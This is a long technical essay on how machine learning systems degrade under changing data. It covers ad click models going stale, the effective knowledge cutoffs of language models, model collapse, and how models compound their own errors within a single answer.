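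Only three of the ten main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance changed significantly. Polarisation fell, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their active time changed. They spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, or support for political violence. Only two of the five alternatives reduced polarisation significantly on their own. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. The researchers expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, since creators would adapt to it, but they could not test this in the experiment.

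Measured effects for YouTube are closer to zero. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of the site. More partisan recommendations changed what participants watched but did not detectably polarise their attitudes. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of months of use.

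Another team audited the real YouTube with bots that started from real users' viewing histories and followed its recommendations. Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, said that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). When the bots switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video became moderate after about 30 videos, while the homepage adapted more slowly (The Brighter Side of News, *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds*). This is good evidence that users' own choices led them to more partisan videos than the recommendations did. But earlier recommendations may have influenced the tastes behind those choices, and a bot that starts from a person's existing history cannot measure that influence.

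## Ad-click models and language models after their data ends

Even a system that influences nobody goes out of date, because its training data ends and the world keeps changing. An ad platform collects new clicks continuously and can retrain its click model overnight. A language model costs far more to retrain, and its developers get no daily record of which answers have become wrong.

### How fast a click model ages

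*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a click model from when Facebook had about 750 million daily users and over a million advertisers. The model sorted impressions with decision trees, then combined the results in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. It beat either method alone by over 3%.

The engineers measured error by normalised entropy (NE). If yᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, pᵢ is the predicted probability and p̄ is the average click rate, then

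NE = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] / −[p̄ log p̄ + (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄)].

The numerator is the model's average log loss, a standard measure of error for probabilities. The denominator is the log loss of a constant forecast of p̄ for every impression. Without this division, a model would seem more accurate on ads that hardly anyone clicks, since "no click" is an easy guess there. Lower NE is better, and a model with an NE of 1 is no better than the constant forecast.

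In the earlier website example, group A clicked on 2% of ads and group B on 6%. A model that has learned both rates has an NE of 0.97 on the log, so knowing both rates exactly improves on the constant forecast by only 3%. If the mix of visitors changes to 50/50, the NE stays at 0.97. If group A's rate rises to 3.5% instead, the NE rises to 1.02, and the outdated model does worse than a constant forecast of the new average.

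To measure how the model's accuracy declined with age, the Facebook engineers trained it on one day of data and tested it on each of the next six days. Error grew with the delay. They estimated that retraining daily instead of weekly would reduce normalized entropy (NE) by about 1%, a useful gain given that the whole redesign of the model had reduced it by about 3%. They suggested rebuilding the trees every day or two and updating the regression almost continuously, because the trees take much longer to train.

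### Outcomes that arrive late

The newest entries in a click log are the least complete, because a click may come minutes after the ad appears and a purchase days later. Facebook's system waited a fixed time and recorded "no click" if none had arrived. A longer wait mislabels fewer real clicks but makes the training data older.

Another approach is to enter every impression as a failure immediately and add a second entry, marked as a success, if the click arrives. Suppose 1,000 people see an ad and 50 eventually click. The log then contains 1,000 failures and 50 successes, so a model trained on it learns a click rate of 50/1,050, or 4.8%, instead of 5%. In general, if the true rate is p, the model learns

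b = p / (1 + p), and therefore p = b / (1 − b).

Engineers can apply the second formula to the model's output or put the correction into the training weights. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* compares both with other methods. With ordinary log loss, the model beat a constant forecast by 7.8%, equivalent to an NE of 0.92. Correcting the output raised the improvement to 13.6%, and correcting the weights gave nearly the same result. The model's ranking of impressions improved much less, from 0.587 to 0.592 on one measure, so the corrections mainly fixed the level of the forecasts, which an ad auction like Bing's depends on.

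### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining keeps a model up to date but makes it more sensitive to random noise. Suppose an ad gets 1,000 impressions a day, and its click rate is about 2% and rising by 0.05 percentage points a day. Engineers estimate tomorrow's rate by averaging recent days.

| Days averaged | Typical chance error | Error from old data | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 points | 0.05 points | 0.45 points |
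| 7 | 0.17 points | 0.20 points | 0.26 points |
| 30 | 0.08 points | 0.78 points | 0.78 points |

A week is the best of these windows. With 100,000 impressions a day, the chance error in a single day's data falls to 0.04 points, and one day becomes the best window. Purchases are much rarer than clicks, so a model of purchases usually needs a longer window, even though older data may make its predictions less accurate.

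Sales and seasons cause a different problem, because recent data may contain nothing like the coming week. Before a one-day promotion on Shopee, an online marketplace in Southeast Asia, customers clicked on products and added them to their carts but waited for the discounts before buying. A model trained on data from those hours would predict few purchases, just before purchases surged. Keeping data from earlier sales might help, but it takes up storage and includes outdated products and prices.

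### Shopee's attempt to train for change

In *A Probabilistic Framework for Temporal Distribution Generalization in Industry-Scale Recommender Systems*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to make Shopee's product search less sensitive to such changes. They found that its inputs fluctuated a lot from day to day but did not drift far. The distribution of the categorical features they tracked differed from the first day's only slightly more after 13 days than after one. They concluded that, over short periods, temporary factors cause fluctuations around a stable core.

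Their causal model gives each user and each product stable factors s, such as a product's category, and time-varying factors v, such as its current sales count. These factors determine a hidden representation z, a list of numbers the model has to infer. The representations determine the observed features x and the outcome y, such as a purchase. Because v affects both x and y, ordinary training picks up associations that may hold for only a few days. For example, a model trained on normal days learns that people rarely buy overpriced luxury goods, then underestimates sales of those goods on a day of heavy discounts.

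Ideally, engineers would observe the same user and product under many different values of v. Zhu and colleagues imitate this by making altered copies of each log entry. They shift statistics such as recent click rates up or down a little, hide parts of the user's history, and blank out some categories. They then derive a lower bound on the probability of the data given the stable factors:

log p(x, y | s) ≥ E[log p(x | z) + log p(y | z) + log p(z | s) − log q(z | x)],

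where q is the model's estimate of z from the features, and the expectation is over z drawn from q. They give q a fixed variance, which makes the last term constant on average. In practice, they minimise

L = L_pred + α(L_recon + L_prior).

L_pred is the usual error in predicting clicks and purchases. L_prior is the squared distance between each copy's representation and the average for all copies of the same entry. Minimising it trains the model to ignore the alterations. On its own, L_prior would be lowest if every user and product had the same representation. L_recon prevents this by penalising errors in rebuilding the original features from z. α sets the weight of L_prior and L_recon.

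On 13 days of data from a smaller market, the method raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.804 for clicks, but only from 0.892 to 0.893 for purchases. (AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success above a random failure.) Training on the altered copies but omitting the two extra terms made almost no difference, so the copies alone do not explain the gain. Methods that search for patterns common to all past periods did worse than ordinary training.

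In a two-week A/B test that included a sales promotion, the new method raised the value of sales per user by 2.33%. The old model's accuracy dropped sharply when the promotion began and recovered only later in the day, even though the platform had switched to hourly retraining. The new model's accuracy dropped only slightly. Much of the average gain may therefore come from one unusual day, and the gain might be smaller in an ordinary two weeks. The result also does not show that the method can handle seasonal changes over a full year, because the researchers' largest dataset covered only 40 days.

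### A language model has several cutoffs

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its developer added no more training text. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021), an early study of how models perform on text written after their training period, trained models on older text and tested them on newer text. The later the text was written, the less well the models predicted it, and making the models larger did not solve the problem.

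The cutoff that a developer states is usually the date of the newest text, but most of the text is older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, looked for the date that best matches what a model has learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. For text, perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

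so it is lower when the model gives the actual tokens higher probabilities. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. This happened partly because new web crawls collect many old pages and old copies of pages, and partly because the software for removing duplicates missed copies that differed only in small details, such as spaces or citation numbers. By contrast, developers deliberately included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times in a dataset called the Pile, and the models they trained on it had an effective cutoff of March 2020.

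Facts about an event may also take years to spread through the web. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on monthly web crawls and found that performance on Wikipedia facts from a given month often peaked after training on crawls from years later. A model is therefore likely to perform worse on facts from its last year of data than on facts from earlier years.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked language models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They ordered the answers by event date and used an algorithm to find sudden drops in accuracy.

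| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Drops in accuracy | Questions refused after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 out of 2 to 0.93 after the first drop, and to 0.05 after the second. Its stated cutoff is accurate in that some of its knowledge extends almost that far, but its knowledge had thinned out nearly two years earlier. GPT-OSS-120B is riskier to use because it kept answering most questions about events it had no reliable information on. Asking a model for its cutoff does not help much either. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave one two years before its measured drop.

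These measurements depend on the questions asked. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tests models for use in financial research, estimates that GPT-5's knowledge ends in the third quarter of 2024, the same as its stated cutoff, but that Llama-3.3-70B's ends ten quarters before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues put the Llama model's cutoff at October 2023, only about two months before the stated date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, partly because developers may collect users' preferences later than the main training text. A forecasting test that uses events from just after the cutoff may therefore be testing the model's memory.

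### New facts, old answers

Even when a model has learned about a change, it may still answer as if the change had not happened. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 language models which province certain old addresses now belong to. They counted a model as having learned about the reform if it named the right province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models passed. When the same questions did not mention the reform or a date, 14 of these 20 models answered with only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a phrase such as "as of" followed by a recent month and year raised this share to as much as 100%.

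The model probably names the old province because its training text contains decades of pages with the old provinces and perhaps a year of pages with the new ones. If nothing in the prefix indicates the date, the old province is the most probable continuation. This is concept drift caused by a missing input, as with the click model that did not receive the visitor's group.

The test may exaggerate the problem, because the old place names in the questions could suggest that the user wanted the old answer. Phan and Nguyen partly addressed this with 80 addresses that left out the province but still named the old district. For these questions, they put the current date in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the models could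 reason and the question itself included the date, 7 of 8 never gave only the old province. These were single runs on a small set of questions, but the differences are large.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, offer a clue to why a date in the system prompt often fails. They gave models sentences that began with "In", a year, and "there", then found the first year for which the present or future tense was more likely than the past. In 13 models without chat training, this year was on average only 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The researchers also asked models directly what year it was. A system prompt with a different year changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. Their experiments with the models' internal calculations also suggest that the two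 depend on different mechanisms. A model can therefore state the right date and still write as though it were earlier.

Models can also know the outline of a recent change but not its details. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 named the correct new province for all 29 old provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. But when Phan and Nguyen asked which new ward, a smaller unit, had replaced an old one, Claude Opus 5.5 was right only 65% of the time and GPT-6 only 40%, even when the question mentioned the reform. Many websites show a map of the new provinces, while very few may mention a given ward.

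### What search repairs

Web search can supply the missing facts. Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prefix before the model answers. This works well for questions that are obviously about recent events.

Search works less well when neither the user nor the model identifies the question as one whose answer depends on the date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1, without search, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed medical intervention. Its answer relied on outdated American standards with higher thresholds and did not mention that the EU had adopted this level as its limit in February 2024. A search might have found the new limit, but Pęzik and colleagues warn that even a model with search may fail to identify such questions or retrieve incomplete results.

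Search can also return old pages along with new ones. Phan and Nguyen gave models passages from before and after the Vietnamese reform. Seven small models with no prior knowledge of the reform still gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions, compared with at most 5% for five models that had such knowledge. The second group also included much larger models, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from prior knowledge. Still, retrieval seems to work best when the model already has enough information to identify the current passage.

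### The cost of newer text

Developers can instead continue training a model on newer text, but the model may forget older material. Li and colleagues tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on 114 web crawls from 2013 to 2024, one at a time. Some versions trained only on the newest crawl. Others also used replay, which mixes in text from earlier crawls. The table gives perplexity relative to a model trained from scratch on text from the whole period, so 5% means the updated model's perplexity was 5% higher.

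| Training method | Earlier crawls | Current crawl | Later crawls | Current PyTorch manuals | Current NumPy manuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest crawl only | 8.5% | −1.1% | 15.6% | −0.2% | 7.3% |
| Half newest, half older | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.3% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Equal share for every crawl so far | 0.1% | 4.5% | 17.8% | 12.6% | 3.9% |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.3% | 3.8% | 17.7% | 5.9% | 0.8% |

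The best amount of old text to replay in training depends on the subject. PyTorch, a machine learning library, came out in 2016, and older crawls mostly contain text from before it existed or about outdated versions. Replay therefore made the model worse at predicting PyTorch's current manual, but it helped with the manuals of NumPy, a mathematical library that dates from 1995. For general web text, half old and half new was a good compromise, and it took less than two-fifths of the computation needed to retrain from scratch every two years. No method helped much with crawls the model had not yet reached, which were on average more than three years ahead. The study measured only how well models predicted text, so it doesn't show how often a model would write code for the wrong version of a library.

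Shopee faces a milder form of this choice because its ranking model trains on each day's data only once, while a language model must retain facts that newer pages may never mention again.

### Model collapse

Newer crawls also contain more text that language models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. They called this degradation model collapse. Early in the collapse, a model loses rare material, which can be hard to notice because average performance may improve. Later, its outputs become repetitive or confused.

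Rare material disappears partly by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages a model writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those passages. There is about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the fact, in which case the next model cannot recover it.

Errors in common material also add up. Suppose each generation estimates only an average from M samples with a known standard deviation σ. The first model's estimate has a variance of σ²/M. The second model learns from samples centred on that estimate, so its own estimate includes the first model's error plus a new one. After n generations, the variance is nσ²/M. With 100 samples per generation, the typical error grows from 0.1σ in the first generation to σ in the hundredth.

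Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers do not throw away all their old data whenever they train a new model. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not collapse. The example with averages shows why. The nth training set now contains nM samples, of which only M are new, so the latest error moves the overall average by only 1/n of its size. The variance becomes

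(σ²/M) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.64σ²/M, however many generations follow. After 100 generations, the typical error is 0.13σ, compared with 0.1σ for the first model. Shumailov and colleagues' own experiments point the same way, since keeping just 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

The two results are therefore compatible, and the dispute is mostly about which set-up resembles real training. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) divides the research into training on synthetic data alone, training with continued access to real data, and training on mixtures of the two. Real web crawls are mixtures, and in some earlier experiments the paper reviews, a model trained on a mixture did worse than the model before it. Other work found that checking synthetic text before training on it can reduce the damage. Even if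 a model avoids collapse, newer data may not improve it. In the example with averages, accumulating data kept the error small but never brought it below the first model's.

*SynthSentry* (2026) reviews experiments in which image generators and programming models also got worse when trained repeatedly on their own output, and language models stayed fluent while losing facts. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites earlier work in which generated text became less varied in vocabulary, grammar and meaning with each generation. These are mostly controlled experiments with known sources, whereas a web crawl does not label which pages a model wrote. According to *SynthSentry*, none of the studies it reviews offers a way to tell whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated.

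The old pages that give models early effective cutoffs probably also protect models from collapse, because people wrote nearly all of those pages. But old pages cannot keep a model's knowledge of recent events accurate. If people publish chatbot answers that still use Vietnam's old provinces, later crawls will contain new pages with outdated facts. Adding more text from before the provincial reform would reinforce the error.

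## Text generators that continue their own mistakes

Model collapse develops over several rounds of training, but a language model also uses its own output as input within a single answer. If it generates a wrong token, it continues from a prefix that contains the mistake.

### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The train leaves at nine". Under teacher forcing, the model receives "The" and must predict "train". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.7 and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The model then receives "The train", even if it predicted a different word, and must predict "leaves". Because all the prefixes already exist, a computer can process every position in a passage at once, which is one reason the method is common.

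In use, if the model samples "trail" instead of "train", it has no real sentence to return to and has to continue from "The trail". Later mistakes can take it still further from anything in its training text. This is exposure bias, a policy-induced shift in which the model's own choices determine the prefixes it receives.

Early neural models often got stuck in loops, and many researchers suspected that exposure bias was the cause. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to continue a Wikipedia passage about a captain trying to get past the Union blockade of Savannah. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, GPT-2 wrote "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" over and over. Once a sentence has appeared twice, a third copy becomes likely, and each new copy makes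 the next one more likely.

### Why errors can grow with the square of the length

Arora and colleagues analysed the problem using a result from imitation learning, the study of how to train a policy by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses records of an expert's behaviour to train a model to predict the expert's action in each situation. Teacher forcing does the same with text, where the prefix is the situation, the next token is the action, and the writer is the expert.

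Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness. Recordings of a careful driver show a car in the middle of its lane, so a learner trained on them has no examples of how to steer back if it drifts towards the edge of the road.

Let ε be the learner's average error per step in the expert's situations, and T the number of steps. If mistakes have no after-effects, the expected total is Tε. In the worst case, one mistake ruins everything that follows, so a mistake at step t spoils T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives at most

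ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than T²ε. The extra error R from using the learner in place of the expert therefore satisfies

Tε ≤ R ≤ T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.1% per token and a text of 100 tokens, we expect 0.1 errors if mistakes don't affect later tokens, and about 4.9 if the first mistake makes every later token wrong. For 200 tokens, the figures are 0.2 and 18.8. Doubling the length doubles the first figure but nearly quadruples the second.

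The upper bound describes the worst case. A learner that can recover from its mistakes will stay near the lower bound, so a language model's performance in practice depends on how well it recovers.

### Do language models recover?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found that text generators recover well from their own mistakes. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on Wikipedia text. They gave it the first 20 tokens of a real article, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens from either the article or the model. Then they scored the next 20 tokens the model wrote. If errors accumulate, the model should do worse after its own text than after the article's, and the gap should widen as that text gets longer.

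Real prefixes improved the output by about 1% at most on standard automatic measures of quality and variety, and the gap did not clearly widen. Human raters scored the quality of the model's writing from 0 to 5, giving it an average of 3.61 after 60 real tokens and 3.59 after 60 of its own. When the researchers shuffled the words of real prefixes, the text immediately afterwards got worse, but the harm shrank as the model kept writing. They acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix entirely would also pass their test.

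Arora and colleagues measured error over much longer continuations, of up to 512 tokens. They needed an expert whose probabilities they could compare with GPT-2's, so they used a copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia. They added up the differences over GPT-2's own text to get R, and averaged them over real text to get ε. For a text of length l, the excess error is

100% × (R − lε) / lε,

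which is zero if exposure bias has no effect. The table gives the excess error for several ways of choosing the next token, along with the share of four-token sequences that were repeats.

| Way of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token (greedy) | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, which compares five drafts | 70% | 81% |
| Random, using the model's probabilities | 39% | 19% |
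| Random, with probabilities spread more evenly | 25% | 16% |
| Random, from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Random, from the tokens that make up 94% of the probability | 49% | 22% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

The upper bound T²ε allows an excess of about 51,000% for 512 tokens, so even the 70% for beam search is much closer to no accumulation than to the worst case, although the paper describes the growth of R as nearly quadratic. *DistillLens* (2026) still uses a version of this measure for small models that learn from larger ones.

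Perplexity, the usual test of a language model, does not capture the effect because it measures error only when the model continues real text. For GPT-2, log perplexity correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with average error on real text, but only at 0.40 with average error on text the model had generated. Testing a click model on ads that the old policy chose has a similar problem.

Some researchers instead score finished text by its perplexity under a second model, but this can reward repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that this score improved as repetition increased in models that refine a whole passage at once. (In that field, self-conditioning is a technique that feeds a model its previous draft.)

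Both studies found that models make somewhat larger errors on their own text, but the size of the effect differed. When He and colleagues compared probabilities directly, the increase was only 1% to 2%, against 39% in Arora's study with the same random sampling. The difference in length probably explains part of this. He and colleagues also had a more reliable standard, because for that test they trained the model on text from a larger model, whose probabilities were therefore correct by definition. Arora's stand-in expert had learned from ordinary text, so its probabilities may be poor after a strange prefix.

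Arora and colleagues argue that the decoding method does not change a model's error on real prefixes, so differences in repetition between methods must come from accumulated errors. That conclusion is too strong, because greedy decoding favours common phrases even after a real prefix. The loops are good evidence that something goes wrong when the model generates text, but they don't show how much of the problem exposure bias explains.

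### Self-conditioning in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models on a task with exact answers. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a value from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model has to add that word's value to a running total. If the first word is "drive", worth 40, and the second is "alone", worth −15, the correct totals are 40 and then 25. The prompt supplies all the facts and the procedure, so the model doesn't have to plan or recall anything from its training.

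Suppose a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that it makes no mistake in t steps is pᵗ, which falls to one half after

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the task ten times longer, which is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

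All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. When they answered directly, without writing out any working, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant error rate, that would require accuracy per turn to be about 95%, which is lower than on the first turn. The first turn is slightly easier because the total starts at zero and there is nothing to add, which could account for some of that difference. But accuracy also kept falling over later turns, which a constant error rate cannot explain.

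Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous answer, even if that answer was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. The decline had to come from new mistakes, caused either by the growing length of the prefix or by the errors in it.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. After a history without errors, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even though the number of turns stayed the same. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning.

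Increasing model size fixed the problem with length but not self-conditioning. After 100 turns without errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect, but their accuracy dropped when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. After many wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

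Thinking removed the effect. Thinking models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Qwen3 versions remained accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removes earlier reasoning from the prefix, so the model works on each turn afresh. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

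Thinking also allowed much longer calculations within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six values when it answered directly, while GPT-5, with thinking, could add 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same fault in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs by AI agents. They judged that about 48% of failures in simulated household tasks, 33% in online shopping and 20% in a general test of AI assistants resembled self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence than the running-sum experiment, because it depends on their reading of the notes and they had no matching runs without the early mistakes for comparison.

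### Copied errors and new errors

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, with thinking switched off. For each record, the model had to write its number in the sequence. It also had to either copy a code and add two integers, or report that the code had come up before. Over 20 runs, the record number was right on all 8,000 lines. This fits with Sinha's results, because a counter only goes up by one, while Sinha's running sum needs a lookup and a two-digit addition on every turn.

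Serval then added 10 to one record number in the model's history, about a quarter of the way through the ledger. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. By Sinha's measure, these later lines would be correct, since each adds one to the line before. The model carried the error forward without making new ones, whereas in self-conditioning the rate of new errors rises.

Putting the true number before every message corrected all 20 runs within two steps. In a harder 200-step test, irrelevant text before each message disrupted the counter in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when the true number accompanied the text. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs, 8 recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again.

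The model also got worse late in the task at recognising repeated codes, even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind. There were 3 errors in 2,682 steps before the halfway point and 5 in 385 after it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can get worse over a long task even if it has made no earlier mistakes.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) complicate the finding that thinking solves the problem. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a question, presented a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply, and asked the question again. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, this reduced accuracy by an average of 37%. All three models did worse, including Gemini, which could use up to 2,048 tokens for thinking. The old answer was harder to disregard than in Sinha's tests because the models faced the same question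 again, whereas Sinha's thinking models had a new calculation to do on each turn. A larger thinking budget might have helped.

Seven smaller models often copied the planted answer. After ten repetitions of a wrong answer to a multiple-choice science question, 75% to 99% of the models' wrong answers were the planted one. With four options, a wrong answer chosen at random would match the planted one about a third of the time. Nam and colleagues picked the planted answers at random, so these were not simply mistakes the models tended to make anyway.

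Text generators also repeat earlier answers that contain no mistake. On one set of open-ended questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different replies in 50 attempts. With five copies of an earlier reply in its context, it gave only 8. Modern models fall into loops like GPT-2's less often, but they can still get stuck repeating a whole answer.

Self-conditioning may also affect the facts within a single long answer. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared how often a claim was unsupported after an unsupported claim with how often it was unsupported after a supported one. The ratio of the first rate to the second rose from 1.08 in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 in one with 8 billion. But the larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim in both situations, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable.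 After a supported claim, the chance that the next was unsupported was 74% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim.

A difficult topic can also produce several errors in a row without one causing the next. Chakrabarti tried to address this by analysing only answers with both kinds of claim. A better test used a stronger model to guide adjustments to the original model's token probabilities between an unsupported claim and the next claim. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors, which suggests that the first error leaves the model in a state where another is likely, though information from the stronger model may have helped directly.

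Newer models also do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D simulations. On one type of task, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. Its score fell less when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Simulations with more steps are harder to get right even without earlier mistakes, so these results do not isolate their effect.

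### When a model treats its own output as evidence

A model that exactly matched the probabilities of the people who wrote its training text would have no errors to accumulate. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault that even this model could have if the people who produced the training data knew something that the data leave out.

In a simple example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. The record includes only which box the expert opened and what was inside, so every opened box in the record contains a prize. A model trained on this record gets no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

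The location of the prize is a confounder, like the searcher's intention in Bing's ad log, because it determined both the expert's choice and the result. The expert's choice was good evidence of the location, but the model's choice is no evidence at all. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its own action as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves the probability of each location unchanged:

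P(prize in box 1 | a = 1) = 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(a = 1)) = 1/2.

Contrary evidence may not be enough to correct a delusion. In another example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that has learned these probabilities plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The table shows the probability the model should then assign to machine 3 being the best, for each way of treating its own choice.

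| Treatment of the model's choice | Before playing | After choosing machine 3 | After winning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 20% | 20% | 8% |

A model that treats its own choices as evidence is more confident in machine 3 even after losing on it than it was at the start. Ortega and colleagues ran three simulations of 20 plays for each method. The model that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three simulations, while the other model found the best machine in all three.

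Similarly, suppose a model trained on doctors' reports has to write about a scan it cannot see. Doctors who wrote "the scan shows a fracture" had looked at the scan, and usually went on to recommend treatment for a fracture. If the model happens to write the same sentence, the most probable continuation is the same recommendation. The problem disappears if the prefix contains the scan results, because the model's own sentence then adds no information about them.

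A larger model or more recordings of the same kind would not help, since the predictions were already correct for the people who wrote the data. But Ortega and colleagues demonstrated delusions only in small simulations, and it is unclear how much of the self-conditioning in language models delusions explain, since the running sum, for instance, has no hidden facts.

### Training on self-written prefixes

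The oldest remedies change the prefixes that a model receives in training. One of them, scheduled sampling (2015), replaces some real tokens in the prefix with the model's own guesses. The model gets some practice with flawed prefixes, but the target is still the next token of the original text. If a guess turns "The train" into "The trains", training still rewards "leaves", which is now ungrammatical.

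DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) avoids this by having the learner act and then asking the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The expert's answers are added to the training data. For example, a driving instructor can show how to steer back from the edge of the road, which the original recordings never showed. If the learner's average error is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its total error over T steps is Tε.

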